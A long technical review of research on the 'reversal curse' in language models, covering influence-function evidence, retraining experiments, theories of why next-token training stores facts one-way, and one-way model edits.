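Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 on 2,244 common four-character Chinese idioms, each with one character missing, to address the objection that people would fail too. GPT-4 filled in the last character correctly 90.6 percent of the time and the first 17.6 percent of the time. They estimate that an average Chinese speaker with a middle-school education would get the first character right more than 80 percent of the time, but they did not test any people.

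The Bible was an exception. GPT-4 could often find the verse before a given one, but it did so by writing out the verse number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. Verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in the many copies online, so the training data contained both orders that this method needs, from verse to number and from number to verse.

All of these results concern models available in 2023. In *Physics of Language Models*, a shorter version of the paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) say that GPT-4o still failed on their examples in October 2024.

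### How the two findings fit together

The influence result implies that adding one training document that gives the name before the description would barely raise the probability of the name when a question gives the description, apart from the boost the name gets just from appearing in the text. The training experiments show that adding many such documents doesn't noticeably raise it either.

The second finding does not follow from the first. Suppose that each presentation of a name-first sentence raised the log-probability of the reverse answer by $\delta$, beyond the effect of the bare name. If the effects added up, $n$ presentations would raise it by $n\delta$. In the experiment with invented people, each fact came in 30 paraphrases, and the search for good settings on the smallest model used ten passes through the data. If the main runs did the same, then $n = 300$. A $\delta$ of 0.01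 would be hard to see on a chart of influence scores, but 300 presentations would add 3 to the log-probability, which should have been detectable in most of the runs. The experiment therefore makes even a $\delta$ this small unlikely, as long as the effects add up.

The effects of individual presentations of a fact need not add up, a possibility that Grosse and colleagues left open. Hundreds of presentations could cause a reorganisation in the model that could not be predicted from the effect of one. The experiments tested for this directly by carrying out the training, and no such reorganisation appeared.

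The influence result also doesn't follow from the training experiments. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned different models from those in the influence study, using short, artificial documents. The same models might have learned both directions from pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a huge and varied collection of text. The influence study adds evidence from models that had learned from real text, and it also covers translation, which the training experiments did not test. *The Reversal Curse* therefore treats the two studies as complementary, and describes its experiment as confirming "a closely related prediction" rather than the influence result itself.

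The influence scores also depend on a series of approximations and on models that only Anthropic can inspect. Berglund and colleagues instead trained models and measured their answers, and they released their code and data. GPT-3's weights are not public either, but outside researchers could fine-tune it through OpenAI's service, and the Llama-1 models gave the same result.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models fill part of the gap between these two studies. They were trained from scratch, rather than given a small change or a late addition, and the researchers knew every sentence in the data. But the models were small, with 12 layers in the main experiments, and their training text was far more uniform than internet text. None of the three studies trained a large model from scratch on ordinary text while controlling the order in which particular facts appeared.

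## Does the influence measurement show what real training would do?

The influence scores agree with the training experiments, but this doesn't prove that the influence method is sound. Influence functions depend on assumptions that large neural networks violate, and they have performed poorly in several tests. If the method underestimates the influence of reversed sentences, part of the order effect that Grosse and colleagues reported would be an artefact.

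### What the formula assumes

The formula predicts how the best weights would shift if one text counted slightly more in training. This prediction makes sense only if there is a single best set of weights, the loss rises in every direction away from it, and the shift is small enough for a straight-line approximation. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, meets these conditions when training also penalises large weights. In that case, the predictions closely match the results of retraining.

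A neural network usually has many sets of weights that fit the data equally well, so a second training run can end with different weights for reasons unrelated to the text in question. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. In some directions the loss surface is flat or curves downwards, so the inverse of the curvature matrix may not exist or may give a shift in the wrong direction.

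Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much this matters. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, removed one random training example and retrained, repeating this for twenty different examples. The table shows how well the predicted changes in test loss correlated with the actual changes, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The last column replaces retraining with the proximal Bregman response, a target they devised.

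| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only twenty removals per network, most of the numbers in the first two columns are hard to tell from zero. As a forecast of retraining, the estimates were close to useless. They were good forecasts of something else, which for an added text $z$ is

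$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^{s})+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{s}\rVert^{2}.$$

Here $\theta^{s}$ is the finished weights, whether or not training reached a minimum. $D_i$ measures how far the model's predictions on training text $i$ have moved from those of the finished model, and the last term penalises moving the weights. At $\epsilon=0$ the finished weights are the minimum by construction, so the derivation is valid again and gives the usual influence formula with the modified curvature matrix that Grosse and colleagues used. For this reason *Steering by Influence* (2026) calls the modified formula the exact influence for a different object. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the same construction as a classical answer to the original formula's poor performance.

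Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates differ from retraining results mostly because the two measure different things. Retraining starts from fresh weights, lets them move freely, and includes the effect of training for longer. Errors from straight-line extrapolation and approximate matrix inversion were typically at least ten times smaller. The same pattern held in a two-layer language model, where stopping training early accounted for the largest share of the mismatch.

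For Astrobia, the score measures whether the name becomes more likely after the description when the finished model is adjusted slightly. The adjustment lowers the model's loss a little on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" and holds its predictions on its training data nearly fixed. Training the model with that sentence in its data from the start could give a different result. Grosse and colleagues checked their approximations against the proximal Bregman response, but they say they did not test how well that response captures real training. A score of 0.1 therefore describes the effect of small adjustments to the finished model and is a poor basis for predicting the result of a new training run.

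### Could the method produce the order effect by itself?

General inaccuracy is unlikely to explain the gap in scores between forward and reversed sentences. Both contain the same words and were scored with the same query, weights and curvature matrix. Rewordings in the forward order kept their scores, while the reversed sentence scored the same as the bare name. Random error would not separate the sentences so consistently by word order, so the method would need a bias that makes it miss what a model learns from reversed sentences without affecting the scores of forward ones.

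Grosse and colleagues describe a possible bias of this kind. Their curvature matrix treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its weights, so it cannot represent learning that requires several weight matrices to change together. Suppose that producing the name from the description depended on the product $uv$ of two parameters that both start at zero. The derivative with respect to each parameter equals the other parameter, so both derivatives are zero. The estimated influence would therefore be zero, yet raising both parameters to 0.1 would raise the product to 0.01. Grosse and colleagues give the example of the formation of induction heads, a mechanism by which language models copy earlier patterns in a text. If models learn facts in both directions through a similar reorganisation, influence functions would miss it.

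Two features of the study make this blind spot larger. It held the attention layers fixed, so it could not detect reverse learning that depends on changing how tokens exchange information. It also estimated the effect of only one added copy. Bae and colleagues found that the error from straight-line extrapolation rose sharply when they removed larger shares of the training data, so the estimate is least reliable for facts that appear in thousands of documents.

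A text's influence may also change during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a small network learned facts about animals and plants in stages. Training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, then hurt once it began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the change of sign. A score computed at the end of training can therefore miss a text's earlier influence. In principle, reversed sentences could be useful at a stage that nobody measured.

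The influence formula does have one property that broadens the order result. Let $g_N$ be the gradient of the name's log-probability given the description, and $g_D$ the gradient of the description's log-probability given the name. Apart from the effect of the bare name, the reversed sentence contributes

$$g_N^{\top}H^{-1}g_D$$

to the query, and this is the quantity that came out near zero. Now turn the test around, so that training gives the description first and the query gives the name. The corresponding contribution is $g_D^{\top}H^{-1}g_N$, which is the same number, because the curvature matrix is symmetric. So, small differences of wording aside, the estimate implies that if learning does not carry over one way, it does not carry over the other way either. Real training is under no obligation to behave like this, but Berglund and colleagues did find accuracy near zero in both directions.

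### Tests on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude that influence functions mostly do not. They fine-tuned two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. They then tested whether influence methods could identify the training examples expected to matter. In one task, the training data mixed 20 harmful examples with 230 harmless ones, and the query was a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model.

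On Llama 2, three influence methods ranked a harmful example first between 0.1 and 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for picking at random. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal activations on the query and on each training example, succeeded 97.7 percent of the time. The influence methods also did worse at matching sentences by emotion or by type of grammatical change, and at finding examples with the same hidden trigger phrase when the data contained several triggers. They did well on arithmetic problems and when half the examples were harmful.

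The paper gives three reasons for the failures. The first is that the damping constant is so much larger than the curvature matrix that little more than the product of two gradients remains. But the supporting theorem requires the curvature to be small compared with the damping. The paper assumes only that the matrix curves in a few directions, and the curvature in those directions can still be large. With a curvature of 10 and damping of 0.1, the correct inverse is about 0.1, whereas ignoring the curvature gives 10. Curvature clearly mattered in the work of Grosse and colleagues, whose rankings became useless without it.

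The second reason, that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, fits what Bae and colleagues found. Li and colleagues regard the third reason, that changes in weights need not track changes in behaviour, as the most fundamental. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data moved Llama 2's weights equally far, by 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply with most harmful requests. However, this compares only the size of the two shifts, and shifts of equal size can have opposite effects on an answer. The influence formula also takes direction into account, because it multiplies a shift by the query gradient.

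These results are a reason not to trust a list of top-ranked texts. A success rate below chance suggests bias as well as noise, perhaps because some harmless examples had large gradients. This matters less when comparing the two Astrobia sentences, because they contain the same words. Li and colleagues also did not test EK-FAC, the approximation used for the Astrobia scores, or any change of word order. In most of their tests, they used an example's category to assume whether it was influential, without removing it to check.

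### Removing the evidence and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues supplied that missing step in November 2026. They picked a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, deleted the sentences that contained it from the training data, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the model trained on the full data gets a test item right, the deleted sentences are presumably the reason, and a sound influence method should rank them among the most influential. They used GPT-2-type models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The grammar items were pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". For facts, the model had to choose the right ending from a list.

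They ranked the sentences by each one's influence on the right version of an item minus its influence on the wrong version. The table gives the share of the top ten that came from the deleted set, for the largest model and the best of three influence methods. Each ranking included millions of other sentences, so even the lowest share is far above chance.

| Property | Deleted sentences among the top ten |
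|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | up to 86% |
| Word order in "which" questions | up to 51% |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | up to 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

The method may not be the only reason for the low scores on facts. The model trained without the Wikipedia evidence for facts got 261 facts wrong that the full model got right, but it also got 158 right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, a model that has never been trained on the word "Warsaw" cannot wrongly give it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance differences between the two training runs could also produce gains, and they would produce losses too. Some of the 261 facts may therefore not have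 depended on the deleted sentences, and no method could have traced those facts to them.

With K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, 66 percent of the top-ten sentences for Wikipedia facts mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19 percent mentioned both. Many were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." This resembles the bare-name effect in the Astrobia test. The researchers scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text more weight.

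Sindlinger and colleagues compared the influence methods with BM25, a standard keyword search that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. For reflexive pronouns, where the shared word is what matters, every sentence in BM25's top ten came from the deleted set, and on "which" questions it matched the best influence method. It did worse on everything else, including facts. But the comparison on facts put BM25 at a disadvantage. The right and wrong versions differ only in the answer, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the answer's name to search for. When they ranked texts by the right version alone, BM25 improved substantially. They also cite two earlier studies in which BM25 beat gradient-based methods at finding texts that state a fact.

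Whatever its failings, the influence method measured an effect of word order in the Astrobia test, which BM25 could not do because it matches keywords regardless of their order.

The retraining data don't show whether the order of the two names matters, because Sindlinger and colleagues deleted sentences that contained both names in either order and counted either order as a success. Their questions always ask for the second name, in forms such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y". If influence does depend on order, their recovery rates for facts would be lower. For example, if five of a fact's ten supporting sentences put the answer first, those five would have little more influence than any other sentence that mentions the answer, so at most five places in the top ten would be easy to fill correctly. The code and models are public, so this could be checked by sorting the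 deleted sentences by which name comes first.

### Training on one sentence at a time

Instead of using the formula, Matelsky and colleagues trained Phi-3 for one step on one sentence and measured how its loss on other sentences changed. They averaged the results over ten sets of invented words. The choice of words made a large difference, and relevant sentences had no more effect than irrelevant ones. They describe the effect as strongly dependent on words and weakly dependent on meaning. Putting the same statements in the prompt worked better, though word order still mattered more than it should have on set membership.

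The paper confusingly calls the effects of training asymmetrical in some places and symmetrical in others. "Asymmetrical" seems to mean that sentence 1's effect on sentence 2 generally differed from the reverse effect, whereas the two were nearly equal in the paper's small image network. "Symmetrical" seems to mean that training on a true statement did not lead the model to favour true statements over false reversals.

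Matelsky and colleagues found that reversed statements gained as much as correct ones, while Grosse and colleagues found almost no influence across orders. The results differ largely because of the scoring. Matelsky and colleagues averaged over the whole sentence, so a false reversal benefited from every word it shared with the training sentence, whereas Grosse and colleagues scored only the answer. To test order properly, Matelsky and colleagues would have had to score only A after B and compare it with A after an unrelated word.

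Their experiment has the same main limitation as the formula, because such a small training step would also miss coordinated changes. The measurements were noisy too. Training on a sentence often helped the model more with a different sentence than with that one.

### What real training confirms

The central claim about order still holds, because experiments that do not use influence functions support it. Berglund and colleagues' test against random names confirms the bare-name result using real weight changes, which can include the coordinated changes that the linear estimate misses. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could have learned the reverse direction at any stage of training and did not, which makes the worry about timing less pressing, at least for small models and uniform text. After training, GPT-3 could also answer newly worded questions that kept the trained order, which confirms that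 rewording alone does little harm.

The influence estimate is the only evidence for the sizes of the effects, for the finding that the order effect was similar across Anthropic's model sizes, and for the entire translation result. The tenfold drop could be accurate, but influence functions have a poor record of predicting the results of retraining, so it's safer to trust that there was a drop than that it was tenfold.

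Grosse and colleagues' caveat about nonlinear learning also still applies to large models trained on ordinary text. GPT-3's failure on new facts is evidence against it, but GPT-3 was trained on those facts during a brief round of fine-tuning. A large model might handle a fact stated in only one direction differently if the fact appeared in the middle of its original training.

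## Why does next-token training store a fact in one direction?

A training step changes a model's answer to a question only if it changes parameters that the model uses to answer it. To explain the reversal curse, we therefore need to know which parameters a step on "A is B" changes, and whether the model uses them when it is given B and asked for A.

### A model that is only a table

Suppose a language model has just four tokens, A, B, C and D, and consists of a table of scores. The table has one row for each preceding token and one column for each possible next token. To predict what follows token $x$, the model takes row $x$ and converts its scores into probabilities:

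$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_{xy}}}{\sum_{y'}e^{s_{xy'}}}.$$

All scores start at zero, so every probability is 0.25. We then train the model for one step, with step size 1, on the text "A B". The step raises the score of the token that came next by one minus its probability, and lowers every other score in the same row by its own token's probability. In row A, the score for B rises to 0.75 and the other three fall to −0.25. This gives the following probabilities.

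| Preceding token | A next | B next | C next | D next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The probability of B given A has risen from 0.25 to about 0.48, but row B has not changed, so the probability of A given B is still 0.25. More training steps on the same text push the first probability towards 1 but do not change the second. GPT-3 behaved in much the same way when Berglund and colleagues trained it on more documents and more paraphrases.

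An influence estimate for the reversed fact would be zero in this model. The gradient of $\log p(B\mid A)$ has entries only in row A and the gradient of $\log p(A\mid B)$ only in row B, so their dot product is zero. Correcting for curvature doesn't change this, because the rows do not interact. The model also has an equivalent of the bare-name effect, because training on a two-token name raises the second token's score in the first token's row.

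### Adding shared parameters

A table cannot generalize at all. Whatever it learned about the text after "president" would have no effect on its predictions after "head of state". Real networks represent each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute their scores with weights that all tokens share. The simplest version has one embedding $u$ of length 1 per token and one weight matrix $W$:

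$$s(y\mid x)=u_x^{\top}W u_y.$$

If the embeddings stay fixed, one step of size $\eta$ on "A B" changes $W$ by $\eta\,u_A(u_B-\bar u)^{\top}$, where $\bar u$ is the average embedding of the tokens the model expected after A, weighted by their probabilities. This changes every score by

$$\Delta s(y\mid x)=\eta\,(u_x\cdot u_A)\,\big((u_B-\bar u)\cdot u_y\big).$$

The first bracket measures how similar the token in the question is to A. If that token is A, the bracket equals 1. If it is B, and the embeddings of A and B are orthogonal ($u_B\cdot u_A = 0$), the bracket is zero and no score after B changes. The reverse direction therefore does not improve, even though the two directions now share every weight in $W$.

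The same bracket shows how a fact can carry over to other wordings. A phrase whose embedding is close to that of A receives almost the full update, so the fact carries over when the input resembles the training text. A reworded question does resemble it, but a reversed one usually doesn't, because a name need not resemble the description that goes with it.

Some similarity between A and B would not help much either. If $u_A\cdot u_B=0.1$, the scores after B change a tenth as much as the scores after A, but that change favours B. In the four-token example, with C and D orthogonal to everything else, one step raises the probability of B after A to 0.46 and of B after B to 0.27, and slightly lowers the probability of A after B, to 0.245. In a large vocabulary, A does gain on unrelated tokens after B, but only by about 0.01 for every 1 that B gains after A.

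Forcing $W$ to be symmetric would make the score of A after B equal the score of B after A, but most word pairs in a language are not reversible. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, consider a related idea, a symmetric loss, and point out that training on "John is tall" might then teach a model to write "tall is John".

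### From one step to a whole training run

Zhu and colleagues proved that the reverse direction stays behind throughout training in a model of this kind. Their training data contain many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order. Let $L(t)$ be the training loss at time $t$ and $L_{\text{rev}}(t)$ the loss on the missing reverse of that pair. Then, with high probability,

$$\frac{L_{\text{rev}}(t)}{L_{\text{rev}}(0)}\;\ge\;\left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\varepsilon},$$

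where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes if the embeddings are long enough. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, training that cuts the loss to a thousandth of its starting value leaves the reverse loss at 93 percent or more of where it began.

The proof assumes fixed random embeddings with very many dimensions relative to the vocabulary size, which makes them nearly orthogonal. It also assumes starting weights that make no strong prediction about the pairs. Zhu and colleagues found that in practice the number of dimensions need only grow with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

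Zhu and colleagues also analyzed a one-layer transformer whose weights all start at zero. It is trained on three-token sentences, "A → B" and "B ← A", in which the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. They proved that the probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer never exceeds one divided by the vocabulary size, which is no better than a random guess. They call the cause weight asymmetry, because training raises the effective weight from A to B but not from B to A.

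This result is narrower than it sounds. In their model, the last token before the prediction is the arrow, and they assume that a token does not attend to itself. All attention therefore goes to the first entity, and the arrow has no effect on the prediction. The transformer is then equivalent to the table above, with one independent row of scores per entity. It couldn't learn from other pairs that one arrow is the inverse of the other, however many it was trained on, so it was bound to fail on the last pair.

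Two other results suggest that the conclusion does not depend on this simplification. Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style network on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in one order. Over ten runs, it learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than random guessing on the missing reversals. Ma and colleagues analysed a one-layer model in which the relation does affect the prediction. They built the inverse relationship into the model by giving the forward and reverse relations opposite embeddings. They also split the weight matrix into a product of two trained matrices, as real transformers do. Such training tends towards the solution that fits the data with the smallest weights, in a particular sense. With forward facts alone, that solution gives every candidate the same score when the model has to predict A.

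### Why knowing one direction is not enough

It may seem odd that a model can assign the right probability to B given A and still have work to do on A given B, since Bayes' rule links the two. Written out in full, the rule is

$$p(A\mid B)=\frac{p(B\mid A)\,p(A)}{\sum_{A'}p(B\mid A')\,p(A')}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every candidate $A'$, so the reverse question requires the entry for B from every row of the table model, while the forward question requires only one row. Answering the reverse question is like looking for the owner of a telephone number in a directory sorted by name.

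Suppose a model has learned about 1,000 equally common people. Given the right person, it assigns the description B a probability of 0.9, and given any of the other 999, it assigns B a probability of 0.0001. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the right person given B is about 0.90. So the weights contain the answer, but getting it this way takes 1,000 separate predictions and great accuracy on improbable descriptions. With a million people, if each wrong person still gave B a probability of 0.0001, the probability of the right person would fall below 1 percent.

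A network can answer the reverse question directly only if it did the equivalent of this search during training, by building an index from descriptions to names. Next-token training on forward sentences does not favor building this index, because the index would not improve any prediction in those sentences.

### Words already read and words still to come

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues briefly sketch a similar explanation. Training on "A is B" may alter the model's representation of A so that it contains information about B. It would make sense to alter the representation of B as well, but they call the gradient update "myopic" because it depends on how well the model predicted B from A, not on any later need to predict A from B. They add in a footnote that a model might still learn, from many examples, to store facts symmetrically.

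Grosse and colleagues suggest that the two directions depend on different layers of the network. A transformer builds increasingly abstract representations of the words it has read, starting from the bottom layers, and works out its detailed predictions in the top layers. When the training text puts the office before the name, the lower layers represent "the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" and the upper layers produce "Zorald Pfaff". In the reversed sentence, the lower layers represent the name. Unless the layers share weights, updating one set does not directly update the other.

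The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns what training rewards and the other concerns where in the model the changes occur. But one-layer models fail in the same way, so the failure cannot depend on the division into layers. Jeon and colleagues trained a one-layer next-token model on pairs of letters. It was right at least 99.8 percent of the time in the trained order and 0.00 percent of the time in reverse. The one-layer transformer of Zhu and colleagues also fails, although it uses the same embeddings for reading and predicting.

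In these small models, a token still has two different roles, as input and as predicted output. Training on "A is B" links A as input to B as output. The layer account may correctly describe how large networks keep the roles apart. Boshi Wang and Huan Sun treat the reversal curse as a binding problem, in which the model fails to recognise the same concept in both roles.

### The choice of what to predict from what

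*The Factorization Curse* places the problem in a more general setting. The probability of a text is a product of conditional probabilities, and one can multiply them in any order. For two tokens,

$$p(x_1,x_2)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)=p(x_2)\,p(x_1\mid x_2).$$

A text with $D$ tokens has $D!$ such orders, or factorizations, so a five-token text has 120. The true probabilities give the same probability for the whole text in every order. Next-token prediction trains a network on only one order, and the network may give quite different probabilities for the same text in the others. The paper calls this mismatch the factorization curse and treats the reversal curse as one instance of it.

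Unlike the simple picture of A and B, this account predicts that adding a copy of each text with its tokens in reverse order should not help if the names have several tokens. Reversal turns "Daphne Barrington" into "Barrington Daphne", so a model trained on the reversed text learns to produce "Barrington" from the description and then "Daphne" from "Barrington". To answer the question, the model must produce "Daphne" first, and neither version of the text trains it to do that from the description.

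Experiments supported this. In one task, a model learned pairs of keys and values, each two tokens long. Next-token training gave 100 percent accuracy when the question supplied the key and 0 percent when it supplied the value, and adding token-reversed copies changed neither figure. Training a model to fill in hidden tokens, with a fixed share hidden, gave 21 and 22 percent, which removed the difference between the directions but left accuracy low in both. One reason is that a fixed share may hide too few tokens to cover a whole name, leaving part of the answer visible. When the share varied at random from none to all, accuracy was 100 percent in both directions.

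On invented biographies of 10,000 people, a model trained on next-token prediction again scored 100 percent at giving the birth date from the name and zero at giving the name from the birth date. A model trained with random-rate masking scored 100 and 68 percent. Its reverse accuracy kept rising long after its forward accuracy had reached 100 percent, so the reverse direction seems harder to learn even when the training covers it.

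The results on real text were much weaker. On questions about Wikipedia passages, a next-token model with 100 million parameters scored 14 percent forward and 4.3 percent in reverse. With random-rate masking, the scores were 11 and 7.9 percent, so masking closed only part of the gap between the two directions. Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 21 percent forward and 5.2 percent in reverse after fine-tuning on the passages. Its reverse accuracy had been about the same before fine-tuning, so it evidently learned nothing from the passages that it could use in reverse.

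Another test checked whether the successful models had merely learned to swap any two things they saw together. Each example linked A to B and B to C, so a model that treated every link as reversible could answer a question about B with either A or C, even though only one was correct. Models trained on text with the items in reverse order, but no marker to show the reversal, gave the wrong one of the two 44 percent of the time, while models trained with random-rate masking never did.

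The account also covers a task unrelated to reversed facts, in which a model was given branching paths and a destination and had to write out the path that leads there. A model trained on next-token prediction was right 50 percent of the time, the same as choosing the first step at random, while one trained with random-rate masking solved every case.

In these comparisons, models with different objectives mostly also had different network designs, which could have affected the results. The researchers therefore repeated the experiments with a single design and report consistent results. Coda-Forno and colleagues have since isolated the effect of the prediction target by training masked models that could read text on both sides of a gap, without ever hiding A, the item that the reverse question asks for. Reverse accuracy fell from 100, 86.4 and 60.2 percent to zero on the three datasets where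 they could run this test, so access to both sides of a sentence is not enough to answer reverse questions.

Next-token prediction rewards predicting later tokens from earlier ones, whichever end of the text comes first, so it doesn't favour a particular reading direction. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which models trained on entirely reversed text learned about as well as models trained on ordinary text. The paper traces part of the reversal curse to this symmetry and proposes adding explicit signals of direction to training. But the table model has the same symmetry and fails for a simpler reason, which is that training fills in only the row for whichever of A and B comes first. Reversed text would fill in row B and leave row A empty.

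### One-way memories and one-way edits

There is also evidence from inside trained networks. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward part, the multilayer perceptron through which Grosse and colleagues computed influence. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) points out that its formula is almost the same as that of a memory with keys and values:

$$\text{output}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

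Here $x$ represents the text so far. Each key $k_i$ responds to a particular pattern in that text, and $f$ converts the match into a weight for the value $v_i$. The paper proposes that each value represents the distribution of tokens that tend to follow the pattern.

A memory of this kind works in one direction. If its key matches A and its value promotes B, reading A activates the memory and makes B more likely. Reading B does not activate it when $u_B\cdot k_i$ is zero, the same condition as in the embedding model. To recall A from B, the network needs another memory whose key matches B and whose value promotes A.

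Researchers have run into the same limitation in model editing, which means changing a particular fact in a trained network without retraining it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, a method that changes the weights of a feed-forward layer. Its edits work in only one direction. The network stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", and changing both takes two edits.

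In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured how general this is. Their benchmark, BAKE, consists of false facts to insert into a model. For example, one edit makes Paris the capital of England, and the reverse test is to name the capital of England. They tried nine editing methods on five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the AlphaEdit method succeeded 98.45 percent of the time in the direction of the edit and 0.88 percent in reverse. A method that puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights reached 51.78 percent in reverse.

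These figures make the problem look worse than an ordinary failure to learn. BAKE includes an edit only if the model already gives the original answer to the reverse question (here, London). The edited model therefore has to drop an old answer as well as learn a new one, and editing methods are designed to disturb other facts as little as possible. But this explains only part of the result, because Xu and colleagues also checked the probability of the new answer, and most methods had not raised it.

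These experiments show that the answer in one direction can change while the answer in the other stays the same, which could not happen if the network answered both questions from a single record. They do not show that ordinary training writes facts in the same way, because an editor that looks up the key for "Paris" and replaces its value is designed to make a one-way change.

The same project also produced an editing method called BIRD, which *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes as adding objectives for both directions. That paper is about masked diffusion models, which are already trained to make predictions in any order. It argues that an edit to such a model can still fail in reverse if it is tied to only one key, so its own method writes keys from both sides of a statement. If this is right, training on both directions and editing both directions are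 separate problems.

### Experiments that tell the explanations apart

In all the explanations, training on "A is B" changes what a model predicts after reading A but has little effect on what it predicts after reading B. They differ on the cause, and on whether next-token prediction makes the failure inevitable. *The Factorization Curse* calls it "an inherent failure" of that objective. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that it depends on how a model happens to encode what it learns.

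Three experiments help because each varied one main factor.

| Factor varied | What stayed the same | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: next-token prediction or blank filling | 2-billion-parameter model, invented people | 0% or 88% |
| Position encoding: learned absolute positions or ALiBi | One-layer masked model, forward facts only | 11.5% or 99.8% |
| Weight decay: below 1 or higher | Next-token training, 12-layer model, invented families | Low, or nearly perfect in some runs |

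In the first comparison, Lv and colleagues fine-tuned a model called GLM on the name-first facts of Berglund and colleagues. GLM can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in a hidden stretch of text. In the trained order, the two objectives gave similar accuracy, 69 and 72 percent. The network had the same layers in both cases, so they alone cannot explain the failure. The objectives also differ in which words the model can see, but the test by Coda-Forno and colleagues indicates that visibility alone would not have been enough.

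Jeon and colleagues ran the second comparison because they think the objective is also an incomplete explanation. A masked model trained on "A is B" learns to recover A from "[hidden] is B", but the reverse question has the form "B is [hidden]". The objective rewards only the first prediction, so something else must explain any transfer to the second.

They show that in a one-layer model, the support B gives to A is $\alpha\,Y_{A,B}$, where $Y_{A,B}$ is the stored link from B to A and $\alpha$ is the attention from the gap to B. With relative position encodings, which encode only the distance between two tokens, position affects the attention but not the stored link, so both sentence orders can use the same link. With learned absolute positions, B's contribution also depends on its position, so less carries over between the two orders.

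The results followed this pattern. ALiBi, an encoding that applies a simple distance adjustment to the attention scores, gave almost perfect reverse accuracy, while the more common RoPE gave 43.1 percent. If only the choice of predicted tokens mattered, we would not expect such a large difference. But the link $Y_{A,B}$ grows only when the model has to predict A with B in its context, which never happens in next-token training on forward facts. So the architecture determines how well the model can use the link in a new position once the training objective has made it form.

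The third comparison is the hardest to reconcile with an inherent limit. Kim and colleagues trained next-token models from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. The training text stated every relation for half the families. For the other half, it gave each parent's sons and daughters but never anyone's father or mother, and the test asked for these. All 27 models fitted the training data perfectly. Every model did poorly on the test when weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, was below 1. At 1 or above, some models still failed and others were almost always right.

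In the middle layers of the successful models, but not the failing ones, each relation behaved like a matrix $M_r$ that scores pairs of people through $s^{\top}M_r\,o$, where $s$ and $o$ are the representations of the two people. Swapping the people is the same as transposing the matrix, since $s^{\top}M_r\,o=o^{\top}M_r^{\top}s$, so one matrix can serve a relation and its inverse. Edits also carried over to the reverse fact in the successful models but not in the failing ones, so one-way editing is not inevitable either.

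This test was easier than the one GPT-3 failed. Family members share a middle and last name, so the question already contains most of the answer, and only about three people in a family are candidates for a given relation. The missing parents also appear as answers elsewhere in the training text, for instance as someone's husband or wife, so the models had learned to predict their names, though never from the child. But the names in Berglund and colleagues' name-first facts appeared only at the start of the fact. The models also saw far more examples of inverse relations in the 500 complete families than GPT-3 saw in thirty facts given in both orders.

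Even so, the result shows that next-token training can produce a reverse link that is absent from the data. It also fits the theory of Ma and colleagues. In their one-layer model, the preference for small weights prevents a reverse link from forming when the data contain only forward facts. Adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" changes which solution has the smallest weights, and the reverse link appears. Weight decay also favours small weights, and with complete families in the data, one shared structure may have needed smaller weights than two separate sets of facts. That would explain why neither thirty extra facts nor a larger network helped GPT-3, though nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates at that scale.

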